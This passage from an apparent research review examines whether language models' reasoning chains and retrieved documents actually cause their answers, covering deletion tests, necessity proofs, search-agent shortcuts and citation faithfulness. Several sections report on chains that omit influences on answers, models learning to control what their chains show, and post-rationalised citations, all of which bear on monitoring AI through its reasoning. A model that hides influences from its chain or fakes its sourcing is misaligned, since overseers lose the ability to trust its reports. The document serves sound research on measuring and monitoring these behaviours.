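The paper also gives 63% for Kimi-K2.5's necessity on news topics, but the label is the same either way.

Some of these labels are doubtful because they depend on the model giving a readable answer to every prompt. When Kimi-K2.5 had to answer immediately, it classified only 3% of the reviews correctly. Basu and Chakraborty tried other wordings, got 0%, and concluded that the model can't do the task without reasoning. But there are only two possible answers, so guessing would get about half right. A score near zero suggests that the scoring software mostly found no readable answer.

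Kimi-K2.5's arithmetic result, the most striking case of scaffolding, probably has the same problem. The model solved 2% of the problems when it had to answer immediately, but it recovered its original answer about 91% of the time when it saw a problem with just one sentence from its reasoning chain. One sentence is unlikely to make that much difference, so unreadable answers may account for much of the 94-point gain.

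OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest necessity on reviews, with its answer changing after 88% of removals. Yet when given a review and one sentence of its reasoning, it returned its original answer only 1.6% of the time, even though the review alone should usually be enough. Here too, the most likely explanation is missing answers, which the test may have counted as changed. Errors in reading answers had already affected another part of the study. Claude Opus's necessity on news topics fell from 73% to 3.5% after Basu and Chakraborty corrected the software that read the answers.

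This weakens Basu and Chakraborty's main conclusion that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is what makes individual steps matter. That conclusion relies mostly on o4-mini and two DeepSeek-R1 models. On reviews, the two DeepSeek models also recovered their answers from single sentences less than half the time. Basu and Chakraborty cite work by Han and colleagues in which reinforcement learning with checkable answers made reasoning 10 to 14 points less faithful.

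The "decorative" labels are better supported because those models did return readable answers. When GPT-5.4 classified reviews, removing a reasoning sentence changed its answer 0.1% of the time. This isn't surprising, since the prompt still contains the review and the model can classify it directly.

A necessity of 0.1% doesn't rule out reasoning with several independent supports. If a chain has just two separate routes that are each sufficient for the answer, removing one step leaves the other route intact, so necessity can be zero. Basu and Chakraborty argue that such a low figure would imply at least 1,000 routes, because necessity could be as high as 1/*k* in a chain with *k* routes. That bound is correct, but it is a maximum, so a low figure doesn't imply many routes.

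A better experiment in the same study kept the models fixed and varied the task. Three models that usually produced decorative reasoning classified short invented reviews, and individual steps mattered more when the models had to weigh conflicting clues. When a review contained one clue, removing a sentence of the reasoning changed the answer 8% of the time for DeepSeek-V3.2, 3% for Claude Opus and 18% for GPT-OSS-120B. When the clues conflicted, as in a review that praised the story and criticised the acting, the figures rose to 28%, 35% and 30%.

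### Tasks that a model can't do without a chain

A proof by He and colleagues shows why a model has to use its chain for some tasks. Almost all current language models are transformers, which produce each token in one forward pass through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can do many calculations in parallel but needs the previous layer's results, so one pass can carry out only a limited number of successive stages. A longer question adds calculations within each stage but doesn't add stages. To get more stages, the model has to write a token and read it back in the next pass.

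Adding a list of numbers is fairly easy for a network because their order doesn't matter, so it can tally them together. Rotations are harder because their order does matter. If you turn a die forwards and then sideways, it ends up in a different position than if you turn it sideways first. The main test in He et al. gives the model a list of rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations and asks for the final orientation. Writing down the orientation after every turn solves the task.

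A task's ceiling here is the best accuracy that any procedure with a fixed number of stages can reach. A task is serial if, for any fixed number of stages, its ceiling is below 100% once the inputs are long enough. For the rotation task, the ceiling is essentially 1/60, the same as guessing.

Their necessity theorem concerns what happens when an experimenter erases a chain, which means replacing it with text that doesn't depend on what the chain contained, such as filler or the question repeated. For every transformer, however it was trained,

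$$\text{accuracy after erasing} \le \text{ceiling}$$

$$\text{accuracy lost} \ge \text{accuracy with the chain} - \text{ceiling}$$

If the ceiling is 40% and the model scores 90% with its chain, erasing the chain must lower accuracy by at least 50 points. The replacement contains nothing from the original chain, so producing it and then answering takes only a fixed number of passes. By definition, no such procedure can score above the ceiling.

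Two further theorems describe the chain. First, if a model exceeds the ceiling, a procedure with a fixed number of passes can't write that model's chains, even approximately. The further the model is above the ceiling, the more its chains must differ from anything such a procedure could write. Second, the answer must be readable from the question and the finished chain in a single pass, because the model has only one pass left.

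He and colleagues trained small transformers to write out every intermediate orientation, which let the models solve lists of up to 128 rotations perfectly. With filler, random tokens or a template in place of the written orientations, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, compared with 1.7% for guessing. Models trained to write down only some of the orientations never did better than guessing. Models trained to write down none could follow about 8 rotations with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight.

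### Erasing and shuffling chains on mathematics problems

He and colleagues then edited the chains of four openly available models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on MATH-500 and AIME, and made the models answer immediately. Replacing the chain with filler lowered the four models' accuracy on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 points. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 69 points on the 2025 AIME and 82 points on the 2024 AIME. The filler served as a placebo and did not account for most of the accuracy gain, so the content of the chain matters a great deal on these problems.

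Shuffling the sentences of a chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. Shuffling the individual tokens was as harmful as erasing the chain, although 33% to 45% of the scrambled chains still contained the answer. The likely reason is that a shuffled chain still has a sentence stating the answer, and the model only needs to find it. The truncation results for Qwen3-32B on the 2024 AIME fit this explanation:

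| Part of the chain kept | Accuracy | Problems whose answer already appeared in that part |
|---|---|---|
| First 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| First 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| First 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

The model's accuracy was slightly lower than the share of cases in which it could read the answer in the text. The shuffling result therefore doesn't mean that order is unimportant when the model writes the chain. The result also gives another reason to doubt the o4-mini figures, because shuffling sentences changed that model's answers on reviews 91% of the time in Basu and Chakraborty's study.

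Nobody knows the ceiling for MATH-500 or AIME, so we can't use the theorem to predict how much erasing should lower accuracy there. He and colleagues describe the accuracy that remains on MATH-500, between 13% and 33%, as the part a model solves without serial computation. That correctly describes what the models did, but some of the problems they failed may not require serial computation. When Qwen3 models attempted the rotation task in words, none scored above 3% without a chain, even with only four rotations. They did just as badly on two related tasks with a ceiling of 100%. A model can therefore lose accuracy because it never learned a one-pass solution, even though one exists.

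Accuracy could also fall because an unfamiliar chain full of filler disrupts the model. He and colleagues erased the chain in four ways, and the resulting accuracies were within 11 points of each other. A reaction to one kind of filler therefore can't explain losses of 50 points or more, though all four methods gave the model unfamiliar input.

### Needed as a whole, dispensable in parts

A third of a model's steps on MATH have almost no effect on its answers, yet erasing the whole chain lowers accuracy by more than 50 points. These findings are compatible because the experiments remove different things. In the pencil example, once "36 − 5 = 31" is written, the model no longer needs "3 × 12 = 36" to give its answer, though it may have needed that step to arrive at 31. Deleting the first step from the finished chain leaves its result, 36, in the second, much as a crop's content can survive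 in the text of an edited tool run. Erasing the whole chain removes both steps.

Chains also repeat results, so a model can often still reach its answer when either of two sentences is removed, but not when both are. The experiment with shortened chains suggests that some other sentences contribute nothing to the answer.

To find out whether the model needed to write a step, an experimenter can remove the step and everything after it, let the model continue many times, and compare the answers with those from continuations that keep the step. Basu and Chakraborty mention Thought Anchors, a 2025 method that estimates a sentence's importance from 100 such runs. Resampling this way takes much more computation than deleting sentences from one finished chain, but it captures the effects a step has on the answer through later steps.

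How many written steps a model can skip depends on the task. The small transformers needed every intermediate orientation on the rotation task, while most models can classify reviews without writing anything first. Mathematics problems vary, and their chains often mix a few necessary steps with restatements and checks that the model could skip.

Even a chain that the model needs can leave out something that influenced the answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this on a difficult medical diagnosis task. They counted a chain as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without one. They then compared the model's accuracy with and without a particular fact about the patient:

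$$\text{minimum share influenced} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the fact} - \text{accuracy without it}}{\text{accuracy with the fact}}$$

If a model is right in 50% of attempts when the prompt includes the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't, sex must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers in the first case. This assumes that including the patient's sex doesn't make the model more likely to reach the diagnosis by other means. In the experiment, sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that needed a chain, and another clinical fact influenced at least 24%. The chains almost never mentioned either influence.

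Bürger and colleagues explain this with a hierarchy of necessity. A model may have to write out one part of a task, such as converting laboratory values into familiar units, but be able to account for the patient's age in a single pass. The chain is then necessary for the answer, but not for the patient's age to influence it. They expect such an influence to show up reliably in the chain only when the model needs many consecutive passes to work it out.

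Experiments with hints suggest the same conclusion. In *Where does hint following and concealment arise?*, Dhoot describes an earlier test in which eleven models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones. When a hint required computation, the models had to write out the working in their reasoning chains.

### Reasoning that a model doesn't write down

The amount of reasoning a model has to write also changes from one generation to the next. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Jeffrey Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that models reason better without a written chain when the base model, the version before further training, has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text better. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve reasoning without a chain.

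They also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can make a model better at controlling what its chain contains. They treat both abilities as imperfect indicators of how well people can monitor a model through its chain, and expect this monitoring to become harder as models improve.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and ability without a chain. The post also discusses looped transformers, which run some of their layers repeatedly before producing a token. Looping gives a model more successive stages without any extra text. He and colleagues note that a ceiling remains as long as the number of loops is fixed, but more loops should allow a model to handle longer problems before it needs to write. In their small transformers, doubling the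 layers from four to eight raised the number of rotations the model could follow from about 30 to about 110.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses such loops. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report for the model, notes that Astra is much better than its predecessor at solving tasks without a chain. According to the commentary, OpenAI attributes this to greater general capability and says the loops were not the cause.

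A label such as "genuine" or "decorative" applies only to one model on one task. If a newer model can solve a problem in a single pass, its reasoning chain may be decorative, even if an older model needed every line of the same chain.

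## Do retrieved documents cause the answer?

A search agent, a model that issues queries and reads the results over several turns, can answer correctly without using its documents as the benchmark intended. This is true even though search looks like the clearest case of evidence causing an answer, since retrieved documents, unlike a chain of thought, come from outside the model and can contain facts it never learned. The agent may have known the answer before it searched. One document may have contained the information that the question's author meant to spread over several, or the question's wording may have led the agent directly to the right page. In the last two cases a document does cause the answer, but the agent never does the long search that the benchmark was supposed to test.

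### Shortcuts built into the question

In *FORT-Searcher*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) sort these shortcuts into four kinds. They study a type of question that developers use to train and test search agents, in which several clues together fit only one answer.

- **Evidence co-coverage:** one page confirms several clues at once. For a question about a holding company with roots in Samoa, a single search snippet named Grey Investment Group and described its hospitality business and its assets across the Pacific.
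- **Single-clue selectivity:** one clue is enough to narrow the possible answers to one or a few.
- **Exposed constants:** the question contains a name, number or phrase that works as a search query. One question repeated a Canadian union leader's remark that people want to work, not protest, and a search for those words returned his name, Jack Munro.
- **Prior-knowledge binding:** the model links the clues to an answer from memory. Given clues about a Roman conqueror, a naval battle and a queen, an agent proposed Cleopatra before its first search and later put her name into a query.

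In one example of single-clue selectivity, the answer is a mid-twentieth-century year. Three clues describe events from that year: a UN convention on refugees opened for signature, an American television network broadcast its first regular colour programme during the last week of June, and two well-known martial artists fought a grappling match in a country on the Paraná River. A fourth clue concerns the UN agency behind the convention. The model is meant to use all four clues to find the year they share.

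The agent's first query used only the television clue. The results described events in June 1951, and from then on the agent treated 1951 as the main candidate and used the other clues to check it. The convention clue would have led to the same year just as well for anyone who remembers the 1951 Refugee Convention by name.

Deng and colleagues prove a lower bound that explains why extra clues don't prevent this. They call a set of clues *P* identifying if only one answer satisfies all of them. For an agent that never guesses and has no prior knowledge of the subject,

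$$\text{expected searches} \ge \min_{P\ \text{identifying}} \max\{M(P),\, d(P)\}$$

$M(P)$ is the smallest number of searches that can return evidence for every clue in $P$. $d(P)$ is the number of searches that must run in sequence because each needs a name or fact from the one before. In the 1951 example, $P$ can be the television clue alone, so both quantities are 1 and the bound is one search. Adding a fifth clue could not raise the bound, because one search on the television clue would still be enough.

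A long search is weak evidence that the retrieved documents affected the answer. On OpenSeeker, an open dataset of search questions, one agent's successful runs averaged 50.2 search calls, but the correct answer first appeared, in a search result or in the agent's own text, after an average of only 2.5 rounds. In 20.0% of these runs, the agent named the answer before any search result contained it.

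Deng and colleagues limit the shortcuts by choosing obscure subjects, taking clues from different sources and blurring names and dates. When they removed these controls one after another, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 92.0% and the average number of search calls in successful runs fell from 92.3 to 30.7. The gain of almost 28 points came from changing the questions, not from any improvement in the agent. Flaws in the harder questions probably explain only a minority of the difference, because a manual audit found that roughly nine in ten had a unique answer and clear wording.

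### Scoring a question by what its full evidence adds

Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Free*, measure whether a question needs all of its evidence. One model, the proposer, writes a question from a chain of linked Wikipedia subjects, with a passage for each. The chain starts from a seed passage and ends at the answer. A second model, whose weights stay fixed during the scoring, then computes how probable the correct answer is with different passages in its prompt. The reading ℓ is the average log-probability per token, the same quantity that Wang and colleagues used for questions without answer options. The gain is

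$$g = \ell(\text{all passages}) - \max\{\ell(\text{none}),\ \ell(\text{seed}),\ \ell(\text{one search}),\ \ell(\text{passage }1), \dots, \ell(\text{passage }h)\}$$

The terms in the braces represent the shortcuts: answering from memory, from the seed passage alone, from the results of a single search, or from any one passage in the chain. Because the largest term is subtracted, *g* is positive only when the full evidence does better than every shortcut. The proposer then earns $3\tanh(g/3)$, which levels off at 3; otherwise it earns nothing for information gain. This reward goes to the proposer for writing the question, whereas information-gain policy optimisation rewards an agent's searches.

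In one case, the chain led from Lake Ontario to Saint Lawrence. With the seed passage left out of the shortcuts, the gain was +1.422. The full evidence made each answer token, on average, about four times as probable as the best remaining shortcut did ($e^{1.422} \approx 4.1$), and the question could have earned a reward of about 1.32.

Including the seed passage lowered the gain to −0.953 and the reward to zero. The score for the full evidence was the same in both calculations, so the seed passage must have scored 2.375 nats per token (1.422 + 0.953) above the previous best shortcut. It also scored higher than the full evidence, making each answer token about 2.6 times as probable on average as the full evidence did. This is plausible, because a passage about Lake Ontario may well name the river that drains it, and the other passages would then only add irrelevant text. In another case,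 a gain of +9.754 fell to −0.117 when Qian and colleagues included the single passages.

GPT-4o also tried to answer 100 questions from each of several methods using only the shortcuts. One of these, Dr. Zero, is an earlier method that rewards difficulty. GPT-4o could answer 81% of its questions from the seed passage alone and 88% from some single passage, compared with 3% and 5% for Dr. Free. Difficulty is a poor substitute for this measure because a question can be hard for a model even when one passage contains the answer.

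The audit covers the same shortcuts that the training penalised, so it can't show whether others remain. For example, the formula never tests pairs of passages, so a question built on three passages could earn full credit even if two were enough. The comparisons also don't add irrelevant passages to the shortcuts to match the length of the full evidence. A high gain indicates how much the passages could help one fixed model, but an agent that later answers the question may still rely on memory.

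### Removing the documents that support the answer

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested how much agents rely on memory in BrowseComp, a widely used set of difficult web-search questions. Without any tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4%. Search raised these scores by 28.5 and 49.4 points, to 73.0% and 69.8%. Two agents can therefore have similar scores even though search contributed much more to one than to the other.

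The researchers then left the search tool in place but removed every document that supported the correct answer. The remaining documents were irrelevant or only looked relevant. On average, six models solved 6.2% of questions in at least one of four attempts, down from 26.1% with no search tool. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

According to *LiveBrowseComp*, agents mostly use search to confirm guesses from memory. More than half of their queries started from information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning. But if agents didn't need documents to give remembered answers, removing the documents should have left the score near 26%, and instead it collapsed. This suggests that agents either withheld answers they couldn't confirm or were misled by the remaining pages. In both cases, the content of the results affected what they did. Confirming a guess also counts as using evidence,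 as long as a contrary page would have changed the agent's answer. The benchmark score overstates how much agents discover, but that is a different problem from agents ignoring what they read.

To measure discovery, the researchers wrote 335 new questions that depended on obscure facts published in the previous 90 days. Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, the eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, which was 14 to 36 points lower than their BrowseComp scores. People solved about the same share of both sets (31% and 30%), so the new questions were probably not much harder to research. Newer models can answer from memory once they have learned these facts, so the questions have to be replaced regularly.

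### Irrelevant documents and unanswered questions

In 2024, Cuconasu and colleagues reported in *The Power of Noise* that adding random documents to a prompt could raise accuracy. When retrieval improves a system's accuracy, some of the gain may therefore come from the presence of extra text rather than its content. However, those models answered from a single prompt, so the result may not apply to agents that can search again after receiving a useless document.

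*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studies what agents do in that situation. The researchers gave each agent a question from HotpotQA, a small collection of paragraphs to search and a limit of eight actions. When the search tool "failed", it returned a paragraph from another question's collection. After each result, the researchers asked the model in a separate copy of the conversation whether the result was useful, so that the question could not influence the run.

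The models described the failing tool's results as useless 97–100% of the time but mostly kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven models answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one of them on its own. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 (40%) right.

Swapping documents therefore has the same problem as swapping Mini-o3's crops, because runs that end without an answer count as wrong, even though Claude Haiku 4.5 could have answered many of those questions from memory. Unanswered runs may also have lowered the *LiveBrowseComp* scores, since the searching agents could keep looking for support while the models without a search tool had to answer from memory.

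Zhang, Wan and colleagues tried several ways to make agents stop sooner. Three smaller models that knew their budget usually waited until the last action to answer, moving from the eighth action to the sixteenth when the researchers doubled the budget. Showing these models a running count of useless results did not get them to stop based on that count either. Software that blocked everything except a final answer after five useless results in a row worked better. Without any additional documents, it raised Claude Haiku 4.5's average success from 50.1% to 59.8% across six conditions, including one in which the tool never failed.

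The failures were artificial, and unrelated paragraphs are easy to recognise. When the replacement paragraphs were on the right topic, the models called fewer of them useless (84–97%), but they still usually kept searching. Without help, only Claude Sonnet 5 partly followed its own judgments when deciding whether to stop.

An experimenter can also check whether an agent uses the right document when it is easy to find. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) describes a test that puts the correct page at the top of the agent's first results, with and without a misleading hint in the question. The agent still has to open the page, so the test must distinguish pages it never opened from pages it read and ignored. After 20 rounds, the software removes the tools and requests a final answer, so fewer questions go unanswered.

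### Deleting one document at a time

Some documents help an agent without containing the answer. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) gives the example of a question about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The first search returned a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. A model with only this passage could not answer the question, but the agent used the name in its next query and found the party.

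To measure such effects, the researchers deleted one document from an agent's search results, let the agent continue from that point and compared the new run with the original. They did this for 23,322 documents. The median deletion did not change the quality of the answer, the quality of the documents found by the next query or the number of turns in the run.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call 35.7% of the documents "bridge" evidence, because deleting them made the run worse on a combined score even though they did not help a model answer on their own. This percentage is much less informative than it looks, because only 3.3% of documents helped a model on their own, so nearly every document whose deletion made the run worse counts as a bridge. The researchers calculate that 35.6% of documents would be bridges if the effect of deleting a document were unrelated to whether it helped on its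 own.

It is also unlikely that a third of the documents mattered. The agent saw up to ten paragraphs per search, while a HotpotQA question typically requires facts from two. Many deletions probably just altered the agent's later steps slightly, as any small change to its prompt might. On average, answers were slightly better after a deletion. Repeating the test with harmless edits, such as swapping two irrelevant paragraphs, would show how often a run gets worse when nothing relevant has changed.

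The evidence on how bridge documents work is stronger. Names concentrated in relevant documents appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant ones.

The Hawaii example also shows that deletion can miss a document's influence when another document repeats the same fact, just as it can miss the influence of a repeated reasoning step. In the same first step, the agent read that Lingle was the state's first Republican governor since 1962. That passage gave both her name and her party, so the agent might have succeeded without the passage the researchers highlight.

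### A citation that supports the answer and a document that caused it

Many search systems cite a document for each statement. Readers can check whether the document supports the statement, but even if it does, the model may not have used the document to produce it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers with retrieved documents in its prompt. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the answer causally depended on the document.

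Suppose a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin. One document in its prompt states this, and another describes Berlin's nightlife. Citing the first document is correct, but it is faithful only if the model took the answer from that document. If the model instead produced the answer from its training and then found a document that matched, the citation is not faithful. The paper calls this post-rationalisation. A model that cites the nightlife document because the word "Berlin" appears in it has post-rationalised and also cited the wrong source.

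In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) found that about one in seven citations was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. They compared an ordinary model with three search agents that other developers had trained from it by rewarding correct answers. The agents post-rationalised about as often as the original model, and one did so slightly more often. This is expected when the reward depends only on the answer.

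Deleting or falsifying the Berlin document to test a citation would have the problems described earlier, because the model can also answer from memory. The test is easier to interpret with facts that can't have been in the training data, such as invented ones, because then the document is the only possible source.

### Separating search from synthesis

An agent can also find the right documents and still answer incorrectly. *Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WebDetective, a benchmark designed to distinguish this failure from a failed search. Its 200 questions don't tell the agent which steps lead to the answer. For example, WebDetective asks who the father of the Australian footballer Kane Cornes is. A conventional question might instead ask for the husband of the stepmother of Cornes's brother, which tells the agent which relationships to look up.

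The agent searches a modified copy of Wikipedia in which the researchers have hidden names along the intended route. It can identify each person or thing in the chain only by visiting the page before it, so it can't jump to the answer through an unrelated page. While building the benchmark, the researchers checked that a language model could not answer from memory, could answer when given the whole chain, and failed when any one link was missing.

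Song and colleagues then score two things separately: whether the agent had enough information to answer, and whether it answered correctly.

| Model | Had enough information (%) | Answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.0 | 50.5 |
| Grok-4 | 74.0 | 50.5 |
| o3-Pro | 71.0 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 72.5 | 21.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16.0 | 24.0 |

GPT-5 had enough information but failed to answer correctly on at least 28.5% of the questions. Qwen3-235B-Thinking found enough information about as often as Grok-4 but answered less than half as many questions correctly, so a better search engine alone would probably not have closed the gap between them. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may be much better at combining what they find.

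GPT-OSS-120B answered correctly more often than it had enough information, so at least 8% of its answers were correct without the evidence defined as necessary in the benchmark. The model may have had partial knowledge or guessed well. A correct answer doesn't guarantee that the model followed every link, even when the question was designed to require them all.

Song and colleagues' definition of "enough information" also includes facts the model already knew. If an agent missed a page, they asked the model about the missing fact directly and counted the fact as available if the model knew it. They also counted a run as having enough information if another model could answer from the pages the agent had visited. A wrong answer in such runs may therefore mean that the agent ignored a page or failed to recall a fact it knew.

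Their own agent, EvidenceLoop, keeps a record of what it finds and checks each proposed answer against its sources. Built on DeepSeek-R1, it answered 25.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 20.0% for DeepSeek-R1 in a standard search loop. Both agents had enough information on 61.5% of the questions. The ten extra correct answers are too few to show that the gain is real, and EvidenceLoop also used several parallel searches and more computation. If the gain is real, it came from handling the evidence better rather than from finding enough of it more often.

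## When do these tests give the wrong verdict?

The tests so far change a piece of evidence and check whether the answer changes too. But the answer can stay the same after evidence the model used is removed, and it can change after an edit to content the model never used.

### Two documents with the same answer

Suppose a model answers questions from two retrieved documents, A and B. In one set of questions, each document states the whole answer. In another set, each document states half, so the model needs both. The accuracies below are hypothetical.

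| Documents in the prompt | Each states the whole answer | Each states half |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 20% |
| Only A | 90% | 20% |
| Only B | 90% | 20% |
| Both | 90% | 90% |

Suppose documents A and B together raise accuracy by 70 points. If each states the whole answer, removing either one leaves accuracy unchanged, while removing both lowers it by 70 points. An experimenter who deleted one document at a time would conclude that retrieval contributed nothing. If each states half the answer, removing either one lowers accuracy by 70 points, so the same experimenter would credit 70 points to each document, although the two together raised accuracy by only 70.

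Documents that each state the whole answer are a case of overdetermination, in which an effect has several causes and each would have been enough alone. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl discuss two arsonists who drop matches in a dry forest, where either match would burn the whole forest down. Under the usual legal test, a match caused the fire only if the fire would not have happened without it, so neither match counts as a cause. Halpern and Pearl allow the test to be applied under a contingency, such as the second match staying unlit. The fire would then have depended on the first match, and the same reasoning applies to the second, so they count each match as a cause. For the documents, this means testing A with B already removed, which gives 70 points.

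Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, tightened the rule so that we may hold other facts at their actual values but may not change them. Both arsonists dropped their matches, so if either match alone would burn the forest, the cause is now the pair, and each match is only part of it. If the forest needs both matches to burn, each match is a cause by itself. Unlike the older definition, the newer one therefore distinguishes redundant evidence from complementary evidence. Under either definition, the experimenter has to test the model with both documents removed.

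### Sharing the credit

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, gives each document its average contribution over all the orders in which the documents could be added. With two documents, and *v* for accuracy,

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(A) - v(\text{neither})\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(A, B) - v(B)\right]$$

This gives A (70 + 0) / 2 = 35 points when each document states the whole answer, and (0 + 70) / 2 = 35 points when each states half. The values add up to the full 70-point gain in both cases, but they are the same for redundant documents as for complementary ones, so an experimenter should also report the accuracy for each subset.

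*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) uses the method to divide revenue among the documents behind a summary. Documents that contribute equally to every combination get equal values, so adding a third document with the same answer would lower each value from 35 to about 23 points. This is a sensible way to split a payment, but a low value for A doesn't show that the model ignored it, because the model may read A exactly as it did before the third document was added.

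The exact calculation needs a result for every subset of documents, which means 1,024 results for ten documents and more than a million for twenty. *Fair Document Valuation* reduces the work by approximating the values with clusters of documents. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that exact values are feasible only for small numbers of documents. It also states that one step in its method treats documents as independent, which is unrealistic because documents retrieved for one query tend to overlap. Overlap also produces overdetermination, so the assumption is least realistic in the cases where the method is most needed.

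*LiveBrowseComp* simultaneously removes all the documents that state the answer. This takes only one extra condition, but somebody has to identify the supporting documents, and the check can miss an answer that the model pieces together from scattered clues. Testing every pair of ten documents takes 45 conditions and reveals redundancy between two documents but not among three.

### When a backup takes over

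Deleting a piece of evidence can show no effect even when the agent's original answer came from it, because agents often have a backup that they use only when they need one. For example, an agent might find the answer on page A and stop searching. When an experimenter deletes page A, the agent searches again, finds page B and gives the same answer. Halpern and Pearl describe a similar case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later.

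Halpern's newer definition suggests a better experiment. We hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle and take away Suzy's throw, and the bottle survives. For the agent, the experimenter deletes page A and blocks the second search, which never happened in the original run. If the agent now fails, its answer depended on page A. The evidence gain for single crops also rules out a second call. Both methods have the drawback of forcing an answer when the model would normally have kept looking.

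Parts of a neural network can also compensate for one another. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) disabled single attention layers, which pass information between the words in a model's input, and found that another layer compensated for the missing one. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might be expected to teach it to cope with losses. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) continue this research. If a researcher disables the layer that reads a crop and the answer hardly changes, the intact model may still have relied on that layer.

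Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that experiments on parts of a network systematically miss causes when each of several is sufficient for the effect. He also warns against joining separate effects into a chain. In an example he takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking. The hiker would also have survived if no boulder had fallen.

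An agent can follow the same pattern. It reads a page with a wrong date, notices a conflict, checks another source and answers correctly. The wrong page caused the check, and the check led to the correct answer, but the agent might also have answered correctly without the wrong page. The experimenter therefore has to test directly whether a document changed the answer, because it may not have, even if it changed the next query and that query changed the answer.

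### Evidence that confirms a correct answer

A document can confirm an answer that the model would have given anyway. Suppose a model would get 95 of 100 questions right from memory, and the documents correct four of the other five answers. Removing the documents lowers accuracy by 4 points, whether the model read all 100 documents or only the four that mattered. The drop correctly measures how much the documents added to accuracy, but not how often the model consulted them. Measuring the change in the answer's probability catches some of these cases, but not those where the probability is already close to 1 without the document.

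Rewriting the document to support a different answer, as Srikanth and Rudinger did with their premises, can show that the document is able to affect the model's answers, but it doesn't show that the original document produced the original answer. A model might ignore documents that support the answer it would give anyway and react only to those that contradict it. If the model keeps its answer, the result is also ambiguous, because the model may have read the altered document and reasonably rejected it.

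### Effects that cancel

Opposite effects can also cancel in an average, as repaired and broken answers do in an accuracy gain. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed a test of written reasoning with this problem in mind. They used a model's internal activity to estimate when it had settled on the correct answer, then compared that with when the answer appeared in the text. Automatic detectors sorted the mismatches into five categories, including "confabulated" steps, where the text continues but the internal estimate barely changes, and "contradictory" steps, where the estimate and the text strongly disagree.

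Li and colleagues tested whether such steps matter by cutting a chain at the flagged step, making the model answer, and comparing the result with that from a cut one or two steps away in the same chain. They used only chains in which exactly one detector gave a clear signal, because mixing categories would let effects of opposite sign cancel.

Cutting the chain at a confabulated step gave accuracy 2.8 points higher than cutting nearby, across 2,088 cases. Accuracy was 5.3 points lower for cuts at a contradictory step, but with only 38 cases this could easily be chance. Restricting the test to steps that set off only one detector also means the results describe an unusual minority of chains, since 68.4% of the flagged steps in a sample of about 12,000 cases set off more than one.

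The comparison with a nearby cut matters because cuts at random places in the chain can come before the model has worked out the answer. Confabulated steps also did 7.8 points better than random cuts, but much of that larger difference may reflect where the cut fell.

In a further test, Li and colleagues removed one source of cancellation but left another. They kept the chains whole and replaced the text of each confabulated step with equally long text from another chain. Average accuracy changed by only −0.2 points, and they conclude that the models actively ignored these steps. But the same replacement raised accuracy by 9.7 points on a benchmark about tracking shuffled objects and lowered it by 8.8 points on PrOntoQA, a logic benchmark. Both changes are much too large to plausibly be chance. If the models had ignored the text, accuracy would not have changed this much on either benchmark,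 so the near-zero average partly reflects cancellation between gains and losses.

Reporting each benchmark separately shows when positive and negative changes cancel out in the average. The experimenter can also average the sizes of the changes, ignoring their signs. Random variation also makes that average positive, so the experimenter needs to compare it with the average after harmless edits.

### When the edit itself changes the answer

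Evidence can also appear to matter when its content does not. The retry loops triggered by corrupted crops are an extreme case, but ordinary edits can also have side effects. Replacing a 300-word page with "No results found" removes the facts, but it also shortens the prompt, changes its format and implies that the search failed.

One way to separate these effects is to add a condition with the new form but the old content. Suppose a model scores 80% with full pages, 77% with a single line that states the answer, and 68% with "No results found". The change of form lowers accuracy by about 3 points, and the other 9 points of the drop come from the missing answer and the suggestion that the search failed. Testing an unrelated, neutral line of the same length would help separate those two.

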